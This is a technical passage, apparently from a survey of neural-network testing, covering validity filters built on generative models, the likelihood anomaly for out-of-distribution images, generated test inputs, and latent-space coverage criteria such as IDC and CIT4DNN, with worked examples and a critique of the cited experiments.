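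### When the stated probabilities are wrong

An expert's probabilities are guesses to some degree, and the estimate depends on them. Suppose snow has a probability of 0.05 and not 0.01, and clear weather has 0.66 and not 0.70. The same 1,000 test results then give a failure rate of 2.4%, half as high again as the original 1.6%. If $p_c$ is the stated probability of class $c$, $p'_c$ the true one and $f_c$ the failure rate in that class, the error is

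$$\lambda'-\lambda=\sum_c (p'_c-p_c)\,f_c$$

Here the error is $0.04\times(0.20-0.004)$, or 0.78 percentage points. If the missing four points had gone to rain instead of snow, the error would have been 0.06 points, because the detector does almost as well in rain as in clear weather. Mistakes matter when they move probability between classes with very different failure rates, so an expert should put most effort into estimating how often the conditions in which the network does worst occur.

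More tests will not reduce this error. With 100,000 tests in the same proportions, the standard error would fall from 0.37 to about 0.04 points, but the estimate would still be 0.78 points too low, so a narrow confidence interval around it would be misleading. Reporting a range is more honest. If the expert can say only that snow has a probability between 0.5% and 5%, with clear weather making up the difference, the failure rate lies between 1.5% and 2.4%, before sampling error.

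Wrong dependencies between conditions can distort the estimate just as badly, even when every marginal probability is right. In the railway table, sharp curves on high-speed lines have zero probability, so if a detector would fail on one in five of them, that weakness does not raise its failure rate. Assuming independence would add 2.4 percentage points to the estimate.

Some of these mistakes are easy to find. A tester can collect 1,000 unlabelled images from operation and count how many show snow, which is usually easier than labelling every obstacle. If snow had a probability of 1%, a count near 50 would be almost impossible. Wiesbrock suggests checking the marginal probabilities and the dependencies against data in this way. Such a check cannot detect differences within a class, though. If the simulator's snow is easier to see through than real snow, the 20% failure rate for snow is wrong,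 and changing the weights will not fix it.

Wiesbrock argues that even a rough probability model is better than none. He cites experiments he and his colleagues reported (Grube, Massah et al., 2024), in which rough models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which picks combinations of properties without regard to how often they occur. The experiments don't show how inaccurate the estimated probabilities can be before the failure rate becomes useless. In his 2026 report, he demonstrates the modelling on a railway example and leaves a full test of a concrete AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods, as the next step.

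## Invalid test inputs and generative models as a filter, from 2020

The sampling methods start from inputs recorded in operation or rendered by a simulator from a stated profile. Tools such as *DeepXplore* instead alter existing images and can produce images that no camera would record and no person could label. From 2020, researchers measured how often this happens and tried to filter out such images with generative models.

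### Why invalid inputs earn coverage

A program that computes square roots usually checks its input and raises an error if the number is negative. A classifier of animal photographs makes no such check, so it will label a picture of a car as some animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022) use this contrast in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* to explain why validity is harder to define for a network, which accepts any array of numbers of the right shape. They call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels.

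Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, showed that without a check on inputs, invalid tests can add to a network's coverage. In ordinary software, an invalid input runs only the checking and error-handling code, so it adds nothing to the coverage of the main logic. In a network, valid and invalid inputs pass through the same neurons, and there is usually no output that means "error".

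If valid inputs to the six-neuron network are pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, the input (50, 0) is meaningless, but it sets $a_1$ to 200, $b_1$ to 400 and $b_2$ to 600. All three exceed their training maxima, so this one input has a strong neuron activation coverage of 3/6, compared with 2/6 for the tests P, Q and R together.

Invalid tests also take up developers' time, because someone has to check whether each failure matters. Dola and colleagues warn that developers may stop using tools that produce many unreadable images. In *Cats Are Not Fish* (2020), Berend and colleagues raised the related concern that an error on an out-of-distribution input may mean only that the training data contained nothing like that input, in which case the error is weak evidence of how well the network performs on its own domain.

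### Reconstruction probability and its threshold

Dola and colleagues judged validity with a VAE trained on the same data as the network under test. They chose a design by An and Cho in which the decoder outputs a mean $\hat\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_j$ for each pixel $j$. The program encodes an image, draws one latent vector $z$ and decodes it. The reconstruction probability is the density of the original image under the decoder's output. With a normal distribution for each pixel, its logarithm is

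$$\log p(x|z)=\sum_j\left[-\ln\big(\hat\sigma_j\sqrt{2\pi}\big)-\frac{(x_j-\hat\mu_j)^2}{2\hat\sigma_j^2}\right]$$

If the decoder outputs means of (0.7, 0.2) and standard deviations of 0.1 for the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.1), each pixel contributes 1.38 − 0.50 to the score, for a total of about 1.77. For an unfamiliar image (0.1, 0.9), the decoder might output means of (0.4, 0.5) and standard deviations of 0.2, which gives −1.74. The score corresponds to the first term of the VAE's training objective and leaves out the KL term, so it measures how well the VAE rebuilds an image, not how typical the image's latent vector is.

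A tester needs a threshold to turn the score into a filter. Dola and colleagues set it with a second dataset, whose images are the same size as the training images but show different things. For MNIST digits they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, they used CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, $2PR/(P+R)$. If the filter is meant to catch images from the second dataset, the precision $P$ is the share of rejected images that come from that dataset, and the recall $R$ is the share of that dataset's images that the filter rejects.

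Suppose four digits score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and four pictures of clothing score 2, 0, −1 and −3. A threshold of 2.5 rejects all the clothing and one digit, so $P$ is 0.8, $R$ is 1 and the F-measure is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 rejects three pictures of clothing and no digits, so the F-measure is 0.86. The tester would choose 2.5, even though it rejects one digit.

The F-measure was 0.99 for the digits and 0.94 for the house numbers, so the filter can separate digits from clothing. These figures don't measure whether it can separate a legible but unusual digit from an illegible one, as it must with generated tests.

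### What three test generators produced

Dola and colleagues ran three tools on eight networks, four for MNIST and four for SVHN, with between 52 and 28,884 neurons. DeepXplore applies lighting, occlusion and blackout changes to images. DLFuzz adds small amounts of noise to mislead a single network while raising neuron coverage. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with a symbolic analysis that searches for inputs meeting a coverage target. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 test images per dataset, and DeepConcolic from one image, with a limit of 12 hours.

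On average, the filter rejected 42% of the generated tests as invalid, but the rate varied widely. It rejected every test DeepConcolic generated. For DeepXplore on MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of the images with occlusion and less than 1% of those with blackout, probably because black patches hardly change a digit on a black background. For DLFuzz, it rejected 36% to 46% of the images on three MNIST networks, less than 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on the SVHN networks.

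They then compared the valid and invalid tests on neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. Applying these four criteria to eight networks and three tools gave 96 comparisons, and in 72% of them the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. This was inevitable in the 32 comparisons for DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests. In the other 64, the published figures show the invalid tests covering at least as much in 38, or 59%. DeepXplore accounts for 27 of these, out of its 32 comparisons, and DLFuzz for 11 out of 32. In five of those 11, both sets scored zero.

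The groups also differed in size, and invalid tests far outnumbered valid ones where the filter rejected nine in ten of DeepXplore's images. On LeNet-4, k-multisection coverage was 7.1% for DeepXplore's valid tests and 62.0% for its invalid tests. The difference in group size could partly explain this gap.

In a smaller comparison, Dola and colleagues took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images that DeepXplore made for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The valid images covered 36 neurons (0.692) and the invalid ones 35 (0.673), but together they covered 42 (0.808). The invalid images therefore activated six neurons that the valid ones missed. Dola and colleagues didn't test whether 100 more valid images would have activated some of those six too. With DLFuzz, the invalid images covered 23 neurons and added none to the 24 that the valid images covered.

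### A second generative model as the judge

Dola and colleagues repeated the filtering with PixelCNN++ to see how much these rates depend on the VAE. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the density of the whole image directly. They set its threshold in the same way and got similar F-measures (0.99 and 0.92).

PixelCNN++ also rejected all of DeepConcolic's images, and it rejected fewer of DeepXplore's than the VAE had. The two models gave very different results for DLFuzz. PixelCNN++ rejected every image made for the MNIST networks, including those for the fourth network, of which the VAE had rejected less than 1%. On SVHN it rejected more than 60%, while the VAE had rejected at most 20%. Dola and colleagues write that the results follow the same trend but that the number of invalid tests is sensitive to the model. The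 42% therefore depends on the VAE as well as the tools, and another filter with an equally good F-measure could give a very different figure.

### Adding likelihood to the search

Rejecting invalid tests after the search wastes the effort of making them, so Dola and colleagues put the VAE inside the search. Their algorithm works with any tool that changes an image in small steps to increase an objective. For each seed image, it repeats the following steps.

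1. Encode the current image, draw a latent vector, decode it and compute the reconstruction probability.
2. Add this probability, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the tool's own objective, such as disagreement between networks plus activation of a new neuron.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects the sum, apply the tool's constraints (for example, that the whole image must brighten equally) and change the image by one step.
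4. Compute the reconstruction probability of the new image. If the network gets the image wrong and the probability is at least the threshold, keep the image and move to the next seed.

Suppose the tool's objective has a gradient of (0.5, 1.0) for a two-pixel image, so the search mostly brightens the second pixel. If the reconstruction probability has a gradient of (0.2, −0.8) and $\lambda$ is 1, the sum is (0.7, 0.2), and the search mostly brightens the first pixel instead. This still raises the tool's objective, but it keeps the image closer to what the VAE can rebuild than the original step would.

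They added this to DeepXplore and compared the combined search with plain DeepXplore followed by the same filter. Each version ran three times with 200 seeds and up to 30 steps per seed. The combined search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. Its valid tests reached at least as much neuron coverage on all eight networks.

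The gain on MNIST comes mainly from the three LeNet networks, where plain DeepXplore found only one to three valid tests and the new search found 29 to 56. On the other five networks, the new search found about 1.4 to 2.2 times as many valid tests as plain DeepXplore. The same VAE guides the search and classifies tests as valid or invalid, so every kept test counts as valid by construction. An error in the VAE would affect both the search and the filter.

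Dola and colleagues also suggest placing an out-of-distribution detector in front of the network in operation, so that the system returns an error for inputs the detector rejects, as ordinary software does for invalid inputs. Testers would then run the network only on inputs that pass the detector, and would test the detector on a wider range.

### Comparison with human judges

Riccio and Tonella compared the filter with human judgments. They ran five generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers of a generative model, and DeepJanus moves the control points of a vector drawing of a digit. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset, starting from images of the digit 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, starting from images of pizza. Two people from a crowdsourcing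 site judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed. In all, 220 people took part.

They tested two automatic validators. The first was the 2021 filter, with celebrity faces as the foreign dataset for ImageNet. The second, SelfOracle, also uses a VAE but no foreign dataset. It fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training data, and the tester sets the share of ordinary images it may wrongly reject, here 0.01%. Together the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human judges 78% of the time.

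The 78% looks much better than it is. The counts below are for the 2021 filter, added up over the generators.

| Dataset | Filter accepts, people call valid | Filter accepts, people call invalid | Filter rejects, people call valid | Filter rejects, people call invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 321 | 19 | 138 | 0 |
| SVHN | 218 | 30 | 78 | 40 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

On MNIST, the filter rejected 138 images, all of which both human judges considered valid, and accepted all 19 images that they considered invalid. A filter that accepted everything would have matched the judges' verdicts on 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the SVHN images, compared with 67% and 70% for this one. SelfOracle matched 83% and 76%, which is somewhat better than the actual filter but still worse than accepting everything.

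The MNIST rejections occur because every training digit sits on a completely black background, while pixel-altering tools leave faint grey noise there. People can still read the digits, but the VAE was not trained on grey backgrounds and reconstructs them poorly. On SVHN, both validators rejected almost all of DeepJanus's black-and-white digits, although people judged 46 of 76 valid.

So the filter measures distance from the training data, not validity as Riccio and Tonella define it. Some of these rejections may still be right for a tester interested in operation. A scanner that always produces a black background will never record a digit on grey noise, even if the digit is legible. But the filter works only as well as the training data match the inputs in operation, and it will reject the new conditions a tester most needs to try, such as a different scanner.

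Neither validator checks whether an altered image still matches its original label. When a tool alters a 5, it keeps the label 5 and counts any other answer as a failure. If the altered image now looks like a 1 and the network answers "1", the network is right but the tool reports a failure. People judged 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images valid but gave only 9% of those the original digit. Across the five tools, only 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label.

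### When foreign images get a higher likelihood

On ImageNet, neither validator rejected any input, not even four Sinvad images that people saw as incoherent patches. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on a wide variety of photographs learns edges, colours and textures from which it can rebuild almost any image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues had already reported a more striking form of this problem in 2018. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they found that generative models can assign a higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to images like it.

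Their main experiments used Glow, a model that turns an image into a normally distributed vector through reversible steps and can therefore calculate the image's density exactly. They report this density in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$ for an image with $d$ numbers, so a lower value means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
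| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on images of animals and vehicles therefore gives a typical image of a house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times higher than a typical image of an animal or vehicle. Images of a single flat colour scored best, at 0.589 bits per number. VAEs and PixelCNN, an earlier relative of PixelCNN++, showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models didn't remove it. A model trained on SVHN, however, gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN.

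Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by comparing the spread of the pixel values. The two datasets have similar average pixels, but SVHN varies less around them. Near a common mean, the expected difference in log-likelihood between foreign data $q$ and training data $p$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\big\}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the model's log density at the mean and the $\Sigma$ are the covariances of the two datasets. The log density usually curves downwards, so $H$ is negative, and data with less spread than the training data gets a higher likelihood.

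Suppose the training values of one pixel follow a standard normal distribution, so $H=-1$ and the variance is 1. Foreign values with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 have a log-likelihood that is higher by $\tfrac12\cdot(-1)\cdot(0.25-1)=0.375$ on average. Over 3,072 independent pixels, the difference adds up to 1,152. The foreign images lie near the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest, but the model would almost never generate an image there, because thousands of pixels would all have to be close to their average at once. In the same way, Nalisnick and colleagues raised the likelihood of both datasets just by making the images greyer.

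A tester with a CIFAR-10 classifier who kept only high-likelihood inputs would therefore let in house numbers and blank grey squares. Dola and colleagues knew of this result and chose MNIST and SVHN because generative models trained on them don't have the problem. The failures occur when the model trains on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST and the foreign images come from SVHN or MNIST, and both of their dataset pairs reverse that order. Their study is evidence that the filter can work on digits, but not that it works on varied photographs.

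### Likelihood regret and other replies

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, designed a score specifically for VAEs. A trained encoder is good at finding latent distributions for images like the training images, and probably less good for foreign ones. They therefore keep the decoder fixed and search for the latent mean and standard deviation that suit this one image best. The regret is the improvement:

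$$LR(x)=\max_{\mu,\sigma}\mathcal{L}(x;\mu,\sigma)-\mathcal{L}(x;\mu_{enc},\sigma_{enc})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood and the second term uses the encoder's own output. A high regret suggests a foreign image.

Take a VAE with one latent dimension whose decoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $z$ and variance 1. For an input $x$, the best latent mean is $x/2$ and the best variance is 0.5. Suppose the encoder always outputs the best variance. For a familiar input $x=2$, the best mean is 1 and the encoder outputs 0.9. For a foreign input $x=0.4$, the best mean is 0.2, but the encoder also outputs 0.9.

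| Input | $\mathcal{L}$ with the encoder's output | Best $\mathcal{L}$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$, familiar | −2.28 | −2.27 | 0.01 |
| $x=0.4$, foreign | −1.80 | −1.31 | 0.49 |

The likelihood bound is higher for the foreign input, as with SVHN, but the regret identifies it correctly.

Xiao and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the foreign data, it was 16.1% with likelihood and 87.6% with regret. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, it rose from 16.5% to 99.9%. Regret still ranks about one in eight of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pairs wrongly, so a filter that uses it would let through many house numbers. It also takes more computation than likelihood because it needs an optimisation for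 each image, and a search that checks an image at every step would have to repeat this each time.

Other researchers changed the score. One group divides the likelihood by that of a second model trained on randomly disturbed images, to cancel out the effect of the background. Another corrects for how simple an image is, using the length of its compressed file, which should count against flat images. Xiao and colleagues report that both work well with Glow and PixelCNN but much less well with VAEs, whose likelihoods differ less between datasets. Tests of whether a likelihood is typical, and not just high, work only on batches of images. Some methods train on examples of foreign data, which helps only if the tester has suitable ones.

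These replies correct the ranking of whole datasets, but the experiments with regret on house numbers and digits don't show how it would rank a distorted pizza against an ordinary one. Riccio and Tonella called effective validators an open problem, especially for varied photographs, and suggested training them on slightly noisy images and adding information from human judgements. The Input Distribution Coverage framework (2023) lets the tester choose the detector. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024, presented at a testing conference in 2025), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues paid human judges instead of using automatic validators, because the validators only compare images with the training data and ignore labels. Maryam and colleagues still list anomaly detection among the methods that researchers should extend to more complex generative models.

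### VAEs, adversarial networks and diffusion models as generators

A generative model can also produce the tests. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, says methods that alter features instead of pixels avoid invalid inputs. Human judges have rated the validity of generated tests less favorably. Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of model on the same search and had 364 people judge the results.

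Besides VAEs, they used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that makes an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The VAE search starts from the latent vector of a real test image, the GAN search from a random vector and a class label, and the diffusion search from random noise and a prompt.

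From each starting vector, the program makes 25 variants by adding random noise and decodes them into images. It scores each image by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class. If the expected class is "pizza", an image with 0.6 for "pizza" and 0.3 for the next class scores 0.3. A negative score means a misclassification. The program keeps the ten lowest-scoring vectors, combines pairs of them and adds more noise. It repeats this up to 250 times, stopping at the first misclassified image. It doubles the size of the noise when a round brings no improvement, and it keeps every latent value within the range seen in training.

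Maryam and colleagues began with 100 starting vectors per model and task and tried two initial noise steps, one small and one larger. The table gives the results for the larger step. The first number in each cell is how many misclassified images both judges called valid, and the second is how many of those also kept their intended label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73 / 36 | 67 / 42 | 35 / 12 |
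| SVHN | 26 / 8 | 30 / 15 | 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 / 4 | 22 / 5 | 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 9 | 71 / 23 | 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 20 / 15 | 86 / 44 | 73 / 63 |

Diffusion did worst on digits and best on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it produced 37 usable tests and the GAN 5, about seven times as many, though the paper's text claims up to 32 times. The VAE's low counts on ImageNet are largely due to its starting images, since the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bears and 25 of 100 pizzas. All 14 of the VAE's misclassified teddy bears were valid, so its count for that class was low mainly because it had few images to start from.

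Even with the best model, many tests were unusable because the images no longer matched their labels. Of 82 valid images that the diffusion model generated as teddy bears, the judges found that 36 no longer showed one. Each of these would count as a false failure in an automatic test. On SVHN, no model gave more than 15 usable tests from 100 starting vectors with either noise step. Larger noise didn't clearly reduce validity. Maryam and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits on latent values and to the labels and prompts.

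Diffusion is also slow, taking one to two seconds per image compared with 0.3 to 12 milliseconds for the VAEs. A search that uses its whole budget generates about 6,250 images per starting vector. Maryam and colleagues propose tighter constraints on the latent space, including regularization during training, and *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) pursues this approach.

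Like other debug tests, these images can't show how often the classifier will fail in operation.

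## Coverage measured in a learned latent space, from 2020

A tester can use a VAE to measure coverage as well as to accept or reject tests. The VAE describes each image by a few latent numbers, and the tester checks which parts of their range the test set reaches. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed this in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*. The manifold is the low-dimensional surface, within the space of all possible pixel arrangements, near which real images are expected to lie. The latent numbers serve as coordinates on it.

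### Manifold combination coverage

The tester divides each of the $k$ latent dimensions into $|P|$ intervals that are equally probable under the standard normal distribution. This cuts the latent space into $|P|^k$ cells, and manifold combination coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. The program uses only the encoder's mean for each dimension, so a given image always falls in the same cell.

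Two dimensions, each cut into three intervals at −0.43 and 0.43, give nine cells. Suppose three images have means of (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, −0.1) and (−1.5, 0.3). The first two fall in the same cell, so the three images cover two of the nine cells, or 22%.

Byun and Rayadurgam trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST and divided each dimension into three intervals, which gives 6,561 cells. They chose the numbers of dimensions and intervals arbitrarily. They measured the coverage of EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit. Images of a single digit covered 14% to 30% of the cells, and all ten digits together covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73% whether the images showed one digit or all ten, so it could not be used to detect missing digits.

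The experiment also used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly the items an image covers are associated with its digit. It was 0.83 for the latent cells, 0.42 for neuron boundary coverage and 0.13 for neuron coverage. A tester who has the labels could count the images of each digit, so latent cells are more useful for features that nobody has labelled, such as slant or stroke width, which the experiment didn't test.

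### Counting combinations of a few dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dola and colleagues put it at about $10^{81}$ for several of their datasets. Their largest CIFAR-10 model has 63 useful dimensions with 20 intervals each, which gives $20^{63}$, or about $9\cdot10^{81}$, cells. Even their smallest digit model, with six dimensions, has 64 million cells, of which 10,000 tests can cover at most 0.016%.

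Many cells also lie where the model puts almost no probability. For example, if all 63 numbers fall in their top intervals, each is above 1.64 and the point is at least 13 from the origin, but almost all of a 63-dimensional standard normal distribution lies within 11 of the origin.

Software testers face the same explosion when a program has many settings, and they respond with combinatorial interaction testing. They pick a small number $t$ and require the tests to cover every combination of values for every group of $t$ settings. For $k$ latent dimensions, the number of combinations is

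$$\binom{k}{t}\,|P|^t$$

With three dimensions, each either low (L) or high (H), there are eight cells and $3\cdot 2^2=12$ two-way combinations. Four tests cover all twelve combinations: LLL, LHH, HLH and HHL. Testers call such a list a covering array. It saves tests because each test covers one combination for every pair of dimensions. However, a network that fails only on HHH would pass all four. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that combinatorial testing assumes most failures come from interactions between only a few factors.

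The model with 63 dimensions and 20 intervals has about 318 million three-way combinations, and each test covers 39,711 of them. Byun and Rayadurgam had named small values of $t$ as future work.

### Input Distribution Coverage, step by step

In 2023, Dola and colleagues combined $t$-way counting with an out-of-distribution filter in Input Distribution Coverage (IDC). They illustrated it with four test images, a network trained on dSprites (a dataset of simple shapes), and a VAE with ten latent dimensions.

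1. **Reject out-of-distribution inputs.** The program computes the likelihood regret of each test and rejects those above a threshold, here 40.3. It rejects one of the four images, which is entirely black.
2. **Encode the rest.** The VAE's encoder turns each image into ten means.
3. **Drop the noise dimensions.** A VAE with more dimensions than it needs leaves some unused, with a KL term close to zero. In their main experiments, Dola and colleagues drop dimensions whose average KL term is below 0.01. Here, five of the ten remain.
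4. **Keep points in the shell that holds the target probability.** In a standard normal distribution with several dimensions, few points lie very close to the origin or very far from it. For five dimensions and a target density of 0.9999, the shell runs from a distance of 0.25 to 5.22. All three images fall inside.
5. **Cut each dimension into equally probable intervals.** With four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
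6. **Count the $t$-way combinations covered.** The example uses $t=1$, so the program counts single intervals.
7. **Divide by the number of feasible combinations.** A combination is feasible if at least one point in the shell has it.

Suppose an image's five means are (1.0, −0.5, 2.0, 0.3, −1.2). The point they define is 2.60 from the origin, so it lies inside the shell, and the means fall in intervals 4, 2, 4, 3 and 1. The image therefore covers five one-way, ten two-way and ten three-way combinations.

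In the paper's example, there are $5\cdot4=20$ one-way combinations, all feasible. The three images cover 11 of them, so IDC is 55%. They could have covered 15, but four of their intervals were repeats. Dola and colleagues show that two more images, produced by the decoder, can cover the remaining nine. High coverage is much harder to reach with a higher $t$. The original three images could cover at most 30 of the 160 two-way combinations, or 19%.

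The feasibility check matters for thinner shells, but it should not change the denominator in the main experiments, which use three-way combinations and 20 intervals. Even a combination of three outermost intervals contains a point only 2.85 from the origin, well within the outer radius, and the remaining dimensions can take whatever values are needed to reach the inner radius.

The filter takes almost all of the computing time. For 10,000 digits, likelihood regret took about 8,200 seconds and the other main steps took about five seconds. A faster detector, ODIN, cut the total for CIFAR-10 from 11,047 to 893 seconds. But of the same 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, three detectors accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845, so the choice of detector can change the score.

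### What IDC responds to

dSprites allows a clean test of whether IDC responds to variety, because its designers generated the images from five known features. Dola and colleagues started with images limited to some values of one feature. They then either added images with a new value or added about nine times as many images with the old values. With two of the six sizes, three-way coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, whereas adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

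Test sets with new values had higher coverage in 585 of the 750 comparisons made before coverage levelled off. The exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. The less varied sets were much larger, so size cannot explain the result. IDC measures variety well on this dataset, whose features match the latent dimensions unusually closely.

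The evidence that IDC tracks failures is much weaker. For each latent dimension, Dola and colleagues built 20 test suites. The first contained all test images in the dimension's first interval, and each later suite added the images in the next interval. They compared three-way coverage with the number of images each network got wrong. Spearman's rank correlation was between 0.99 and 1 for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1 for three ImageNet classifiers.

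The experiment did not control suite size. Each suite contains the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of failures can fall. Suppose a network fails on 2% of images everywhere in the latent space, and each interval contains 500 images. The suites then contain 10, 20, 30 failures and so on, and the correlation between coverage and failures is 1 even though failures have nothing to do with an image's latent position. The number of images would predict failures just as well. The experiment shows that the failures were spread across the intervals, but not that a suite with higher coverage finds more failures than another suite of the same size.

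The comparison of IDC with neuron criteria started with each dataset's full test set and added 1,000 generated images at a time, for a total of 25 additions across the three datasets. The images came from DeepXplore, several DeepTest transformations and DLFuzz, and had passed the out-of-distribution filter.

| Criterion | Additions that raised coverage by less than 1% |
|---|---|
| IDC, three-way | 5 of 25 |
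| Distance-based surprise coverage | 8 of 25 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 19 of 25 |

IDC rose significantly more than neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and likelihood-based surprise coverage. Its advantage over the other two criteria in the table was not significant ($p=0.07$ for strong activation and 0.55 for distance-based surprise). All the criteria measured the same images, so suite size does not favour any of them. But a larger rise is better only if the added images are worth testing, and the experiment did not compare them with 1,000 additional ordinary images.

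In a last comparison, they split the MNIST test set into digits leaning left and digits leaning right. The mutation score (the share of altered networks detected) was 100% for the full set, 100% for one half and 93% for the other. IDC was 59% for the full set and 36% and 33% for the halves. The mutation score therefore barely reflected that half of the slants were missing. IDC would probably have dropped somewhat for any half of the test set, because smaller sets cover fewer combinations.

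### Suites of equal size

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, controlled for test set size when they compared manifold combination coverage with neuron criteria. They used seven latent dimensions and divided each into intervals containing equal shares of the encoded training images, because the encoded images may not follow a normal distribution. For each criterion, they went through a large pool of images in the same random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to a fixed number.

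The pools for the classifiers combined new and artificially corrupted images. The pool for the steering networks came from drives recorded under different conditions from the training data. Byun and colleagues also measured what they call semantic balance, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions of the suite and the training data. The divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. If the training data is split 50–50 between two classes and the suite is split 90–10, the midpoint is 70–30 and the balance is about 0.85.

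The table shows two of the three network types, with six intervals per dimension.

| Network | Failures, random suite | Failures, latent coverage | Balance, random suite | Balance, latent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet | 11.0% | 7.1% | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| Digits, ResNet | 11.0% | 7.6% | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 11.4% | 11.5% | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 11.2% | 11.6% | 0.985 | 0.977 |
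| Steering, LeNet | 16.0% | 46.7% | 0.637 | 0.770 |
| Steering, ResNet | 17.1% | 40.0% | 0.641 | 0.766 |

Selection by latent coverage found fewer failures than random selection on digits, about as many on CIFAR-10, and more than twice as many on the steering task. Byun and colleagues attribute the steering result to the change in driving conditions, which favours criteria that give novel inputs higher scores. Whether latent coverage finds more failures than random selection therefore depends on the data, and the perfect correlations for IDC do not show this.

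Uncertainty was a better guide to failures on the classifiers. Byun and colleagues found that 43% of the images on which the CIFAR-10 ResNet was least certain were failures. Combining uncertainty with latent coverage lowered the share to between 35% and 40%.

The balance score shows why the choice of reference distribution matters. On the steering task, latent coverage produced suites whose labels were closer to those of the training data than a random suite's labels were. But if the pool had been recorded in operation, the random suite would be the representative one. Its 16% failure rate would estimate the operational rate, and the 46.7% from latent coverage would overstate it almost threefold.

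### Generating rare inputs with CIT4DNN

A decoder can turn uncovered parts of the latent space into new tests. Byun and Rayadurgam first sampled at random, generating about 300,000 digit images with a VAE that also receives the intended label. A classifier with 99.15% accuracy on real digits got 1,000 of them wrong. They inspected these by hand and judged 663 to be valid failures, about one for every 450 generated images.

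Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, replaced random sampling with a covering array. Their tool, CIT4DNN, can also target rare inputs, which lie in a shell that holds little probability. Their small example has two latent dimensions with four intervals each and targets the part of the distribution between densities of 0.97 and 0.99. This part consists of a thin shell near the origin and an outer shell at a distance of 2.898 to 3.255 from it.

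1. The program builds a covering array for each shell. Each row of the array names one interval for every dimension. A constraint solver excludes rows whose cell doesn't touch the shell. The four central cells reach only 0.95 from the origin, so the outer shell has 12 feasible cells out of 16.
2. It samples a point from each row's cell. Suppose the row requires the first number to be between −0.67 and 0 and the second to be above 0.67.
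3. If the point lies outside the shell, the solver looks for squared coordinates that satisfy both the intervals and the radii. Squares of 0.04 and 9 add up to 9.04, which gives a distance of 3.01. Restoring the signs gives the point (−0.2, 3).
4. The decoder turns each point into an image.

The covering array depends on the number of dimensions and the settings, but not on the dataset, so a tester can reuse it. Swapping its columns produces further tests. For example, a swap turns a point near (−0.3, 3) into one near (3, −0.3).

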